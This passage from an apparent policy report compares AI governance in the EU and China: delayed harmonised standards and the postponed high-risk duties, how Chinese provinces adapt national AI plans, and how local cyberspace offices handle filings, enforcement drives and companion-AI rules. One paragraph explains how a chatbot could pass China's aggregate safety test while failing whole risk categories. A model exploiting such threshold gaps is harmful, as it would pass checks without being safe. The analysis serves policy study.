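The gap also weakens existing bodies, since all 27 states have named their equality bodies and similar offices. Under the amended Article 77, these bodies request the documentation of a high-risk system from the market surveillance authority, which has to obtain it from the company if necessary. Where there is no such authority, they lose this route. They keep their powers under other laws, so a data protection office, for example, can still act against the unlawful use of personal data by an AI system.

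Some supervision still comes from outside the country. The AI Office covers the models and systems in its remit, and other member states can act against the same product on their own markets. Neither would cover a recruitment tool that only Austrian employers use.

### Many authorities, one text

Once the authorities exist, they have to agree on what the Act means. *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*, by the international law firm CMS, warns that each of them, along with 208 bodies that protect fundamental rights, may interpret the Act differently. Its examples include the Greek recycling agency and a regional economic inspectorate in Madeira.

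The figure of 2,000 comes from lists of regulators in 38 product categories, including toys, lifts and fertilisers. Most of them would have to deal with the AI Act only when a product in their field contains AI. But the 41 market surveillance authorities on Cabas Arráiz's map are surely too few, since Ireland alone has 15 and the Netherlands plans ten. The real number lies somewhere in between and depends on whether one counts every office with a possible role or only those with AI work to do. CMS's conclusion that all states had met the deadline for notifying their authorities cannot be right, because the Future of Life Institute found that 18 states had still not finished ten months later.

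CMS thinks the Act's safeguard procedure will solve most problems of inconsistency, though not in the first years. When an authority in one country restricts an AI system, it notifies the Commission and the other states. If another authority or the Commission objects, the Commission consults the first authority and the company and decides whether the restriction was justified. The procedure can correct an authority that is too strict, but not one that reads the Act leniently and never restricts a system, because there is then no restriction to object to.

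The legal scholar Thibault Schrepel has mapped national AI laws and bills since 2021. *One AI Act, twenty-seven administrations* (Schrepel, 2026) finds that more than half of them apply the AI Act, and concludes that the single market is now tested less by national rules than by how countries enforce them. This fits the pattern of the designations, in that governments have mostly accepted the text but differ in who applies it and with what resources.

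### Standards that were due in 2025

The Commission asked the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC for standards on high-risk systems in May 2023, a year before legislators finished the Act. The standards were due in April 2025. When the organisations missed that date, the Commission updated its request in June to move the deadline to August 2025, which they also missed. The first standard appeared in October 2026, 18 months after the original deadline, and the others were still in development.

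The delay is probably partly because the drafters began work on the standards before the law's wording was final, and then had to adapt their drafts to the 2024 text.

The Act's duties apply even when a standard is missing, and a company may show in its own way that its system is accurate, robust and open to human oversight. But the Act describes these qualities in general terms. With a harmonised standard, a firm that sells software for ranking job applicants could run the prescribed tests, record the results and be presumed to comply unless an authority showed otherwise. Without one, the firm has to decide which tests to run and which error rate is acceptable, and it cannot be sure that each authority will agree. If a standard with different tests appears a year later, the firm may have to redo much of the work.

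Standards can also decide who carries out the assessment. Under some EU product laws, a manufacturer that follows harmonised standards may check its own product instead of paying an independent body. The AI Act has a similar arrangement for biometric systems such as remote face recognition. If no harmonised standard or official substitute exists, the provider must use a notified body. In June 2026 most member states had not finished naming the authorities that designate these bodies, so the delays in standards and in naming authorities made each other worse.

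As a stopgap, the 2026 amendments let testing bodies already approved under certain EU product laws assess the AI in products covered by those laws. Bodies that meet certain conditions may do this for 18 months from July 27, 2026. That period ends in January 2028, about six months before the duties for AI in products begin. To continue after that, the bodies need a designation under the AI Act itself.

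The first published standard covers quality management, the procedures by which a company organises and checks its work. It does not specify how accurate the recruitment firm's rankings must be. Standards for particular industries are supposed to follow, but under the amendments these should build on the general ones, so they cannot be ready first. By October 2026 the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models. It refers companies to a code of practice, which does not carry the same presumption.

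### How the delay became law

On November 19, 2025, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, which the European Parliament and Council later amended and passed. The Commission warned that the two delays, together with a lack of testing bodies and guidance, could "jeopardise the effective entry into application" of key provisions. It listed a dozen sets of guidelines that it was still preparing, including ones on which systems count as high-risk and what their providers must do. Those duties were due to start in less than nine months.

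The Commission wanted the high-risk duties to begin a set time after it confirmed that standards or other support were available, and by December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028, at the latest. The final law dropped that link and kept only the two dates. Companies now know when the duties start, but the duties will start even if the standards aren't ready. A recital says that the Commission should have the supporting measures ready in time, but it sets no consequence if they are late.

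Passing the law took eight months. Negotiators for the European Parliament and Council missed an expected agreement in late April 2026 because they disagreed about products already covered by EU safety laws. The European Parliament (2026) adopted its position on June 16. The Official Journal dates the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) to July 8, although the European Parliamentary Research Service gives May 29 as the date of adoption. The journal published it on July 24, and it came into force on July 27, six days before the high-risk duties would have started. Until then, companies had to prepare for that deadline even though most people expected it to be dropped.

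The disagreement over products ended with AI in machinery no longer falling directly under the Act's high-risk requirements. Instead, the Commission must write corresponding requirements into the separate regulation on machinery. These are due to apply by August 2, 2028, but they could also be late.

The law did not suspend any rules that already applied, according to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. The original bans and the duties for general-purpose models stayed in place, and most transparency duties began on August 2, 2026, as planned. The law also added a ban on AI systems that produce realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or sexual material involving children. This ban has applied since December 2, 2026, 147 days after the date of the law that created it, compared with 234 days for the original bans. Legislators can evidently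 still set a short lag when a duty does not depend on a standard, although national authorities will have to judge whether a company's safeguards against such images are "reasonable and adequate".

### Was postponement justified?

The Commission defends the postponement mainly on grounds of cost and legal certainty. It estimated that the whole package, which includes the postponement, could save between €297 million and €433 million. Starting without standards would have been hardest for small companies, which cannot easily pay lawyers to work out what an unwritten standard will require. Each authority would also have had to interpret the Act by itself, so the requirements would have differed between countries from the first day.

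The missing standards are a better reason for the delay than the missing authorities. The transparency duties and bans also depend on national authorities, and the EU let the transparency duties start on time in August 2026 although several states had no supervisor. Missing authorities alone were therefore not enough reason to postpone a duty. They are also a poor reason, because a government that dislikes a rule could then delay it for everyone by not appointing a supervisor.

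The missing standards do not clearly justify postponing every high-risk duty, because keeping logs and writing technical documentation require much less guidance than proving that a system is robust enough. The EU could have started the simpler duties in 2026 and postponed the rest. Companies would have objected to complying twice, but regulators would have gained a year or more of records.

The Commission also skipped a formal impact assessment, saying that the amendments were "technical in nature" and offered no policy options that it could meaningfully test. But a 16-month delay can be compared with other options. Without an assessment, nobody formally weighed the savings against the harm that badly tested systems might do in hiring, education or border control during those months.

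*The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a New York Times report that fears about competitiveness slowed the Act's implementation and that shortages of staff and money hampered enforcement. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that civil society groups urged EU leaders in November to back full enforcement. The newsletter belongs to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict AI rules, but the Commission itself presented the Omnibus as part of a programme to strengthen the EU's competitiveness.

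The most lasting effect comes from an exemption for older systems. The high-risk duties apply to a system that was on the market before the start date only if its design later changes significantly. The exemption was already in the 2024 text, but the postponement moved its cut-off date too. Under the old timetable, a company that first sells a recruitment tool in November 2027 would have had to meet the high-risk duties from its first sale. Now it can go on selling new copies indefinitely without meeting them, as long as the design does not change significantly. A competitor that launches a similar tool in January 2028 has to comply at once.

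How much this matters depends on how often companies change their systems and on what an authority counts as a significant change. AI products tend to change quickly, but the 27 member states may differ on which changes are significant. Companies have a reason to call their updates minor, and in a state with no authority nobody will check. Only systems intended for public authorities have a fixed deadline, August 2, 2030, by which their providers and users must comply even if the systems haven't changed.

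## What Chinese provinces copy from national AI plans and what they leave out

When China's central government issues a plan instead of a binding rule, provinces have more freedom than EU member states because each province writes its own version. Researchers can compare that version with the national plan to see what the province kept.

Most of this research concerns the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which the State Council issued in July 2017. Its goals were to catch up with the leading countries by 2020, achieve breakthroughs in basic research by 2025 and lead the world in AI by 2030. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a US think tank, treats the plan's release as the start of a period of ambitious goals, heavy investment and "minimal regulation". Because it was an industry plan and not a safety mandate, it shows how provinces handle national goals that do or don't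 suit them, but not how they handle a safety duty.

### How fast the provinces responded

Khanal and colleagues collected 580 provincial policy documents from 2017 to 2022 with "artificial intelligence" in the title. They measured each province's response in four ways:

| Measure | What Khanal and colleagues counted |
|---|---|
| Existence | Whether the province issued a medium- or long-term AI plan that cites the national one |
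| Speed | The days between the national plan and the provincial one |
| Intensity | The number of AI policies the province issued |
| Breadth | How many of five kinds of policy instrument it used: rules and permits, financial incentives, training and grants, information-gathering, and publicity |

According to the text of one article, Jiangxi was the first province to follow the national plan with its own, about six weeks later. The article's table gives 81 days for Jiangxi and 70 for Guizhou, so it is unclear which came first. By the end of 2019, 17 provinces had a plan. The city of Beijing issued one only in May 2023, almost six years after the State Council. Seven provinces still had none at that point: Hainan, Hebei, Inner Mongolia, Ningxia, Shanxi, Tibet and Xinjiang.

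Some provinces with a late plan, or none, were still active in AI. Beijing's plan came late, but the city had nearly 30% of China's AI companies and set up the country's first national pilot zone for AI in February 2019. Khanal and colleagues suspect that Beijing was successful enough to follow its own path. They add that its party secretary, Cai Qi, was so close to Xi Jinping that he did not need to prove his loyalty by responding quickly. Hebei issued nine AI policies and Inner Mongolia eight, though neither had a plan. Qinghai, by contrast, had a plan within 149 days but then issued only three policies and used one kind of instrument.

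The date of a plan is a poor measure of what a province does about AI. Provinces with stronger companies, universities and economies tended to take longer to issue one. Khanal and colleagues think that some others copied the central text to show loyalty, without working out how to apply it locally. They inferred this from the plans' dates and the provinces' capacities, and did not measure how much wording each province reused. If they are right, a plan issued soon after the national one can be a sign that the policy was diluted.

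### Which provinces did the most

To explain the differences, Khanal and colleagues used qualitative comparative analysis, a method that looks for combinations of conditions that regularly come with an outcome. It suits a few dozen cases, too few for most statistical methods. The four conditions they chose were the strength of a province's AI companies, the strength of its AI research, its income per head and its political authority. The score for authority depends on how many full members of the Communist Party's Central Committee were born, studied or worked in the province.

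In the "fuzzy-set" version of the method, a province can belong partly to a group. Khanal and colleagues ranked 30 provinces on each condition. Third place counted as almost full membership of the "strong" group and 27th place as almost none, with the borderline between 12th and 13th. A province belongs to a combination only as far as its weakest condition allows, so one with excellent companies and little political weight barely belongs to "strong companies and strong authority". Each combination then gets a score:

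sum of min(x, y) ÷ sum of x

Here x is a province's membership of the combination and y is its membership of the outcome, such as "issued many policies". A province with x = 0.8 and y = 0.6 adds 0.6 to the top and 0.8 to the bottom, which lowers the score. The score is 1 if x is no greater than y for any province. The combinations below scored between 0.86 and 0.98.

| Outcome | Combination of conditions | Provinces |
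|---|---|---|
| Issued a plan | Strong research | 14 provinces, including Beijing, Sichuan and Jilin |
| Issued a plan | Strong companies and authority | 11 provinces, seven of them also in the row above |
| Issued it early | Strong companies and authority, weak research | Anhui, Fujian, Guangdong, Shandong |
| Issued many policies | Strong companies, economy and authority, weak research | Anhui, Fujian, Shandong |
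| Issued many policies | Strong research and economy, weak authority | Hubei, Tianjin |
| Used many instruments | Strong companies, economy and authority, weak research | Anhui, Fujian, Shandong |
| Used many instruments | Strong research, economy and authority, weak companies | Shaanxi |

The results for issuing a plan mean little, as Khanal and colleagues acknowledge, because most provinces issued one. Jiangxi, possibly the first province to do so, fits neither combination. The speed result is also doubtful, because the article uses Guangdong and Anhui as examples of early action even though its day counts put both in the slower half of the 24 provinces with a plan. The article also dates Chongqing's plan to 2020 in the text and to early 2018 in the table.

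The four conditions allow 16 combinations across 30 provinces. In the analysis of instruments, 13 combinations occurred, eight of them in only one province each, and one of the two results consists of Shaanxi alone. The analysis is therefore more useful for suggesting explanations than for testing them.

Neither wealth nor pressure from Beijing explains Guangxi's AI policies well. This poorer southern region ranked low on all four conditions, yet it issued 20 AI policies and used all five kinds of instrument. Its leaders hoped that AI would strengthen trade with neighbouring Southeast Asian countries, and from 2019 they held an AI summit for those countries.

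*AI Policy Models in China and the United States*, by Lin Zhu, Wilson Wong, Alfred Wu and Minqiang Zhu, puts more weight on wealth. It examines 200 official documents from 2016 to July 2024. According to *Beyond the AI Cold War* (2026), a summary from Wu's own Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy, the two national governments took different approaches, but their regions came to resemble each other. California and Guangdong both worked with universities and technology companies to stay at the front of the field, while Montana and Qinghai wrote modest, general policies.

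The four researchers conclude that money and technical capacity matter more than the political system. But they chose eight regions from the extremes, so their comparison reveals little about provinces in the middle or exceptions like Guangxi.

### Which national goals the provinces left out

Khanal and colleagues also counted how often certain terms appear in the national plan and in the provincial ones:

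| Term | National plan | All provincial plans together |
|---|---|---|
| International competition or competitiveness | 14 | 11 |
| Defence | 11 | 14 |
| National security | 8 | 4 |

The 24 provincial plans mention national security only four times in total. Several provinces, including Beijing, Shanghai and Jiangsu, mentioned neither national security nor defence. Most mentions of defence came from provinces with large military industries, such as Shaanxi, Jilin and Sichuan, which saw defence as a market for AI. The competition that Anhui's plan referred to was with other Chinese provinces that had published their plans sooner.

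Provincial texts also gave basic research less attention. The State Council considered China weak in AI theory and wanted breakthroughs, whereas the provinces wrote mostly about companies, services and applications. The aim of world leadership varied by province. Beijing adopted it openly, Shaanxi wanted to lead in AI for defence, and Yunnan planned products for South and Southeast Asia.

A province that leaves national security and defence out of its AI plan may be keeping to its own responsibilities rather than adopting national policy selectively, because both are mainly the central government's job. National security and defence are also different from AI safety. A plan could mention national security eight times without mentioning model testing, or require careful tests without using the phrase.

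Counting how often a document uses *anquan* (safety or security) would not reliably measure how concerned its writers are about the dangers of AI. *“人工智能+”应用场景（第一批）* (2025), a list issued in April by Guangdong's AI and robotics leading group, sorts 30 types of use for AI into manufacturing, education, medicine and *anquan*. In that list the word refers to a field in which to use AI, but the count would include it.

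### Did the provinces raise the growth targets?

The evidence on growth goals seems much clearer at first. Khanal and colleagues added up the output targets that provinces had set for their AI industries, in billions of renminbi (RMB):

| Target | National plan | Sum of provincial targets | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core AI industry, 2020 | 150 | 432 | 2.9 |
| Related industries, 2020 | 1,000 | 1,958 | 2.0 |
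| Core AI industry, 2025 | 400 | 704 | 1.8 |
| Related industries, 2025 | 5,000 | 4,670 | 0.9 |

The first row is less reliable than it looks because it includes estimates. Beijing, Zhejiang, Chongqing and Hubei had no target for 2020, so Khanal and colleagues used growth rates to estimate one for each from their 2022 to 2024 targets. These estimates total RMB 190 billion, including 112 billion for Beijing, whose plan came out in 2023. Without them, the provincial sum is 242 billion. Shanghai accounts for 100 billion of that, but its target was for the "important" AI industry, not the core one. The targets of the remaining eight provinces add up to 142 billion, slightly less than the national target.

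The provinces probably aimed higher than the centre, because these eight almost reached the national figure without Beijing, Shanghai or Zhejiang. But "nearly three times" overstates what they had promised for 2020. The 2025 targets support the same moderate conclusion, since only eight provinces had set one for the core industry and Beijing's RMB 300 billion alone was three-quarters of the national figure.

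*Cengceng jiama*, the habit of each level of government raising the targets set by the level above, may explain some of this, and so may competition between provinces for the same companies. Either could happen without enthusiasm for the national plan. The figures show what governments promised, not what their industries later produced.

### A comparison of 66,000 pairs of texts

In *Dual-Axis Policy Entailment*, Chang, Ang and Sun (2026) trained a language model to compare pairs of earlier and later policy paragraphs, instead of counting words. The model first decides whether the two paragraphs concern the same policy and, if so, whether the later one continues, broadens, narrows or reverses the earlier one. Experts labelled 1,000 pairs for training and testing. On paragraphs it had not seen, the model agreed with the expert labels about as well as two experts agreed with each other.

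The researchers analysed 66,053 pairs of AI-related paragraphs from 1980 to 2024. The later paragraph broadened, narrowed or reversed the policy in 9.7% of the national pairs, 7.6% of the ministerial pairs and 1.6% of the provincial pairs. They found 1,147 cases of broadening, 86 of narrowing and 18 of reversal since 2013. They conclude that change comes mainly from the centre and that provinces mostly continue and carry out existing policy.

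The gap between levels is smaller than these percentages suggest, because about 94% of the provincial pairs concerned different policies, compared with 84% of the central ones. Among pairs that concerned the same policy, about half at the centre and a quarter in the provinces showed a change of direction, so the centre changed direction about twice as often, not five or six times. Jilin also pulls the provincial average down, because it supplied more than a quarter of the provincial pairs and had the lowest rate of change, 0.5%. In Anhui the rate was 15.5%, higher than at the national level.

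These results do not show whether provinces dilute safety rules. Detecting dilution requires comparing a national text with its local version, but the model mostly compared a government's later documents with its own earlier ones. The "broadens" label covers wider subsidies as well as stricter duties, so an increase in its use could mean more safety or less. The labels are also hard to apply. In 20 cases, two experts both judged that a later paragraph continued, broadened or narrowed a policy, but they chose the same one of those three labels in only seven. Chang and colleagues suggest that their method could find places where local versions narrow central policy, but they have not yet reported such a comparison for AI.

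### AI Plus in Chongqing

Comparing a national plan with one local version shows in more detail how safety provisions are handled. The State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), dated August 21, 2025, is the central text of AI Plus. It is only a plan, but it contains safety provisions that a province could keep or drop. Chongqing, a city with the rank of a province, issued its own citywide action plan 114 days later, the Chongqing Municipal Government's *重庆市推动“人工智能+”行动方案* (2025).

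In *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, Faveri and Bhasin (2026) found that 68 of 74 national strategies included the ethical use of AI, but warned that governments can adopt such language without following through. The table below therefore compares the actions these texts set out for officials, not just their wording.

| State Council provision | Chongqing's version | Result |
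|---|---|---|
| Keep AI "secure and controllable" as a general principle | The same phrase | Survives |
| Manage AI by category and level of risk | A mechanism for this | Survives |
| Build the security of models, data and applications | Testing platforms for large models and AI agents, and standards for safety evaluation | Grows |
| Use AI in public security and disaster response | The same, with face recognition, fraud prevention and major events named | Grows |
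| Monitor AI technology, give early warning of risks and respond to emergencies | Encouragement for companies to monitor data leaks and privacy risks | Shrinks |
| Improve ethical codes for AI | Research on AI ethics and safety risks | Shrinks |
| Prevent risks from opaque models, hallucinations and algorithmic discrimination | None | Vanishes |
| Improve AI laws, security assessments and the filing of AI services with regulators | None | Vanishes |
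| Introduce AI into government work in a "safe, steady, and orderly fashion" | More AI in government work, without this condition | Vanishes |
| Supervise the risks of state investment in AI | A bonus for state companies, whose AI research spending counts as profit in performance reviews | Vanishes |

Chongqing also added protection for personal privacy and confidential information to its safety paragraph.

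Chongqing's plan leaves out the provisions on national laws and the filing system because these belong to the central government and the city had little to add. It had less reason to leave out hallucinations and discrimination, since a city that builds a testing platform could test for both. Its evaluation standards may still cover these risks. The published plan is also marked as abridged, so the full version may contain some of the missing provisions.

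State investment is the clearest case of selective adoption. The State Council wanted better rules for judging how state investors in AI perform and for supervising their risks. Chongqing acted on performance by rewarding companies that spend more, but its published plan contains nothing on the risks.

Expanding the use of AI in public security may even create new risks, because face recognition and the detection of illegal online content can harm people the systems misidentify. These uses make a city safer only in the government's sense of *anquan*, and they do not make AI systems more reliable.

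Chongqing's safety paragraph is more practical than the national one in that it names the city's CAC office and its data bureau as responsible, whereas the State Council gave no particular agency responsibility for safety. But the city's paragraph contains no deadline or number, and it consists mostly of encouragement and guidance. For adoption, by contrast, the State Council wants new smart devices and AI agents to reach a penetration rate above 70% by 2027, and Chongqing plans to pass 70% in 2026 and 80% in 2027.

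If O'Brien and Li are right about countable targets, the city's officials will work harder on the 80% than on the testing platforms.

### How far the pattern holds

Other provinces also added growth figures to AI Plus, although the national document sets no target for industrial output. Hunan Provincial Government's *The Implementation Plan for Implementing the State Council's "Artificial Intelligence+" Action* (2025) calls for an AI industry worth more than RMB 120 billion by 2027. It also sets goals of about 50 industry-specific models and 200 typical uses. Hunan issued this plan in 67 days, after taking 575 days to respond to the 2017 national plan.

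Shanghai turned the national document into a call for funding applications. The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *2025年度上海市“人工智能+”行动项目申报工作的通知* (2025) sets targets of at least 100 technical breakthroughs and 200 model projects by the end of 2027. It names four abilities to strengthen: models, training data, computing power and public services for industry. The State Council listed eight such supports, the last of which was safety, but Shanghai's four do not include it. This omission is weaker evidence than Chongqing's plan, because an economic office distributing money has less reason to discuss safety, and Shanghai has a separate AI regulation.

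The claim that provinces amplify growth goals and drop security goals is therefore half right. Provinces usually set higher or additional growth targets, though the 2020 figures exaggerate the difference. They also dropped most of the 2017 plan's language about national security and international rivalry. Under AI Plus, however, Chongqing narrowed the safety provisions rather than dropping them entirely. It kept data protection, testing and policing, which its own offices can handle, and left out most of the provisions about how models can fail.

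One city is not enough to establish a pattern across 31 provincial-level governments. A better test would code every province's full AI Plus plan for each national safety provision, as the table above does. If richer provinces kept more of the provisions about model failures, limited capacity would be a more likely explanation for the omissions than lack of interest. If provinces with many AI companies kept fewer, local economic interests would be the better explanation.

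The central government's own safety paragraph was the last of 14 numbered points and, like Chongqing's, had no deadline. Some of the weakness in the provincial versions therefore came from the national text, which a province could copy word for word without committing any company to a test.

Chongqing Municipal Government's *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划* (2026), the city's AI plan for 2026 to 2030, includes safety among its main goals. Chongqing wants its system of safety governance and supervision to be "basically" complete by 2030. The same sentence in the plan sets targets of more than RMB 250 billion for the core industries of the "intelligent economy" and a penetration rate above 90% for smart devices and agents. The latter matches the national target.

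## How local offices enforce China's binding AI rules

Provinces can pick what suits them from a national AI plan, but on paper they must follow all binding rules. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026), an overview of these rules by the Chinese law firm Han Kun, begins with the rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, and ends with the 2026 rules on AI companions.

The main rule for chatbots is the Interim Measures of 2023, which cover services offered to the public but not models that a company only tests or uses internally. Providers must file any service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes most public chatbots. They file through the local cyberspace office, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026).

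### What the provincial office checks

A company in Hangzhou that builds a chatbot on its own model assesses the model's security itself. It sends the results to the cyberspace office of Zhejiang province, along with its list of blocked keywords, its test questions and its rules for labelling training data. The provincial office reviews the documents and tries out the model. If satisfied, it passes the case to the Cyberspace Administration of China, which makes the final decision and publishes the filing.

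The tests come from a technical document that the standards committee TC260 issued in 2024 and later developed into a national standard. A company needs at least 10,000 blocked keywords and at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks. Testers draw 1,000 of the questions, and the model must answer at least 90% of them acceptably. It must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions that it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a set that it should answer.

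An office can check these numbers quickly, but the 90% threshold applies to the whole sample. If testers spread 1,000 questions evenly over 31 risks, each risk gets about 32. A model could give an unacceptable answer to every question on three of the risks and still pass. A careful examiner would notice, but the threshold does not require her to reject the model.

The list of risks starts with content that violates "core socialist values", followed by discrimination, breaches of business ethics, violations of other people's rights, and answers too unreliable for sensitive fields such as medicine. The *Digital Rights Report July 2026*, from the advocacy group Human Rights in China, describes a study published that month which found that Chinese technical standards for generative AI increasingly contain political requirements. A pass does not show whether the office spent more time on censorship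 or on safety.

An application that only calls a model another company has already filed needs only registration, a lighter procedure that the local office handles without a decision by the CAC. This avoids testing the same model many times, but an application can differ a great deal from the model it uses. A homework tutor and a virtual girlfriend may run on the same filed model, with different instructions and users.

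Once a service is online, its provider must display the model's name and its filing or registration number. Anyone with a phone can check this, and companies can enforce it on one another. Huawei, for example, added checks to its app store for filings and for labels on AI-generated content.

### More than 2,000 filings and registrations

By October 31, 2026, 1,245 services had completed filing and 955 applications had completed registration, according to the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Ten months earlier the totals were 748 and 435, as MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reported. Together with the CAC's totals for February and August, these figures give the monthly pace:

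| Period | New filings per month | New registrations per month |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 37 | 28 |
| January–February 2026 | 24 | 23 |
| March–June 2026 | 48 | 29 |
| July–August 2026 | 62 | 67 |
| September–October 2026 | 67 | 112 |

The Chinese New Year holiday probably slowed registrations in January and February 2026. Registrations more than doubled in July and August, just after a national enforcement drive against unfiled and unregistered services. The drive may have pushed companies to register, which would be a success for the rule. But more filed models mean more applications built on them, so registrations might have risen anyway. If they stay high while the CAC concentrates on other violations, industry growth is the more likely explanation.

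Most filings come from Beijing, Guangdong and Shanghai. Beijing had 325 by October 28, according to the city's announcement. By November 11, Guangdong had 230 and Shanghai 213. Together they account for about 62% of the national total for the end of October, and the other 28 provincial-level governments average about 17 each. These figures are approximate because local offices publish filings in batches. Guangdong's next notice, on November 24, added 36 services at once, some of which the CAC may already have counted in October.

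The concentration of cases mostly reflects where AI companies are, and it gives offices very different amounts of practice. Beijing's examiners have handled hundreds of cases, while an office with 17 cases since 2023 has handled about one every two months.

Local governments also have their own reasons to want high numbers. In *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026), the Beijing government presented its 30% share of the country's filed models as an industrial achievement. A city that competes on this figure has little reason to turn companies away. The CAC makes the final decision on filings, which limits how lenient a local office can be. Registration has no such check, so local offices are more likely to be lenient there, but the published totals leave out rejections and cannot confirm this.

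### Drives ordered from Beijing

Filing reaches only companies that come forward, so the CAC relies on campaign-style enforcement to find the others. In 2025 it ran a national drive against the misuse of AI, and in April 2026 it started another against "chaos" in AI applications. The first stage of the 2026 drive targeted providers that had not filed or registered their models, weak content filters, missing labels on AI-generated material, and data poisoning (planting false or harmful material in training data).

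The CAC reported these results for the first stage of each drive:

| Item | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI products dealt with, such as apps and agents | over 3,500 | over 14,000 |
| Items of content removed | over 960,000 | over 6 million |
| Accounts penalised | over 3,700 | over 26,000 |

*中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua on the 2026 stage, also reports over 1,300 AI goods taken off sale and nine open-source datasets.

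The drives move fast. Shanghai's office began its part on May 13, 2026, about two weeks after the CAC announced the campaign, and finished on June 26. It covered 17 platforms and over 4.87 million items. EU member states, by comparison, had a year to name their AI authorities, and most missed the deadline. The CAC needed no new law or institution, and its local offices knew it would ask for results within weeks.

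But 4.87 million items in 45 days is about 108,000 a day, far more than officials could read, so the platforms must have removed nearly all of them, mostly with automatic filters. The number therefore depends on how much material the platforms host and how strict their filters are. Shanghai's share also looks odd. If its items are among the six million or so that the CAC counted nationally, the city accounts for at least 70% of them. This may be because large platforms such as Xiaohongshu and Bilibili are based there, but its office may also have counted differently from the others.

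Shanghai's 2025 drive removed over 820,000 posts and penalised three unregistered services. The three penalties, though very few, are better evidence that the office enforces the filing rule than the removals are, because filing is the provider's duty and users wrote or generated the posts. For breaches that no other law covers, the Interim Measures provide for warnings, correction orders and suspension of the service, but no fines.

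None of these reports gives the number of services inspected, so outsiders cannot calculate what share broke the rules. They also leave out wrongful removals and repeat offenders. A rise from 960,000 items to six million could mean more violations, more enforcement effort or a lower threshold for removal, and officials whose superiors judge them by the total have no reason to find out which.

### What local offices add

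Local offices carried out the drive in different ways. Zhejiang ordered companies to improve how well their models judge meaning and to repeat tests frequently, and it examined the safety of training data. Jiangsu opened a channel for public tips on five kinds of violation. Guangdong combined technical scans with company visits and summonses for managers. In Xinhua's account, only Zhejiang's orders dealt mainly with the models themselves. Xinhua gave each province a single sentence, so the real differences may be smaller.

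Shanghai's work across 2026 is a clearer example of selective adoption. Its office ran more than 20 drives that year, removed about 8.34 million items and penalised almost 1.09 million accounts, according to its own summary, *携手共筑良好生态，“清朗浦江・2026”网络生态治理交出年度答卷* (2026). AI misuse was one of several priorities, which also included protecting the city's property, car and high-tech companies from harmful information. The office published a guide for platforms on protecting these companies with the city's economic agencies and the Shanghai Stock Exchange.

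The two priorities can overlap. Jiefang Daily's *上海以法治之光点亮清朗之城* (2026) describes a Shanghai technology company that faced a series of articles written with AI to damage its reputation. When the company asked for a correction, it received a demand for RMB 2 million in "consulting fees" and RMB 300,000 to take the articles down. Police treated the case as extortion. By July, they had investigated more than 100 cases of rumours about companies in the city. This work protects people from a real harm, and it is also the kind of AI enforcement that a city government has most reason to fund.

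Enforcement campaigns have become routine in Shanghai, as the newspaper notes with approval, although campaigns are supposed to be short. Several agencies have also run a separate series of joint campaigns every year since 2023, and the 2026 round has seven priorities. Officials use training, compliance advice and warnings as well as penalties. With about two campaigns a month, supervision in the city is nearly continuous, but its subject keeps changing. A company can expect an inspection on the subject of the current campaign and may wait a long time for one on anything else.

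### The rules on AI companions

In December 2025 the CAC published draft rules for AI systems that imitate human personality and build emotional relationships with users. The CAC and four other agencies issued the final text on April 10, 2026, and it took effect 96 days later, on July 15. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) compared the two versions. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation that publishes the annual *State of AI Safety in China*, belongs to TC260's working group on AI safety, so it has inside knowledge of the process but is not a detached observer.

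| Subject | Draft | Final text | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Services covered | All human-like AI | Only services offering continuous emotional interaction, with exceptions for tools such as tutoring bots | Softer |
| Users in serious danger, for example of suicide | A person must take over the conversation | The provider must take "necessary intervention measures" and contact a guardian or emergency contact | Softer |
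| Protected mode for minors | One mode | Several modes for different ages; parental consent for under-14s | Stricter |
| Virtual partners and relatives for minors | No complete ban | Complete ban | Stricter |
| Content that could lead minors to copy unsafe behaviour or develop extreme emotions | No specific ban | Banned | Stricter |

The final text also has a friendlier tone towards industry. It adds childcare and support for people with special needs to the uses the state encourages.

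Concordia AI thinks the agencies removed requirements that companies could hardly have met at scale. Human takeover is the best example, since a service with millions of users would need trained staff on call day and night. But it was also the easiest requirement to check, because an inspector could test whether a person actually answered. Now the inspector has to judge whether an intervention was "necessary" and sufficient, which requires private chat records and some knowledge of suicide prevention. The central agencies weakened this duty before any local office had to enforce it.

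Chinese companies can influence national drafts through local channels. According to Jiefang Daily, a company used a consultation office in a Shanghai neighbourhood to propose adding a renewal procedure to rules on exporting personal data, and the final version included one. It is unclear whether the companion rules changed in the same way, but the provisions that were softened are mostly those that would have been expensive for companies.

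The ban on virtual partners for minors is easier to enforce. An inspector can open an account as a 13-year-old and see what the app offers. But a child can still get around the ban by entering a false age if the app's age checks are weak.

The CAC's notice of November 2026 lists one companion-type service among the 133 that completed filing in September and October. That seems low for a rule that had applied since mid-July, but it may understate compliance. Companion apps built on another company's model need only local registration, which the notice does not break down by type, and some companies may have filed their services before the category existed. The number of companion apps that still offer virtual partners to minors would be a better measure, but no published figure covers it.

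Local offices did have a reason to look at protections for minors at the time. Jiemian's *上海深入整治AI应用乱象，严防技术滥用侵害未成年人* (2026) dates the second stage of the national drive in Shanghai to late June. In that stage, the city's office focused on AI misuse that harms minors, among other things. A drive against harmful content can uncover bad companion apps, but checking whether an app has suitable modes for different ages requires a different kind of inspection.

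### Loss of control and biological weapons

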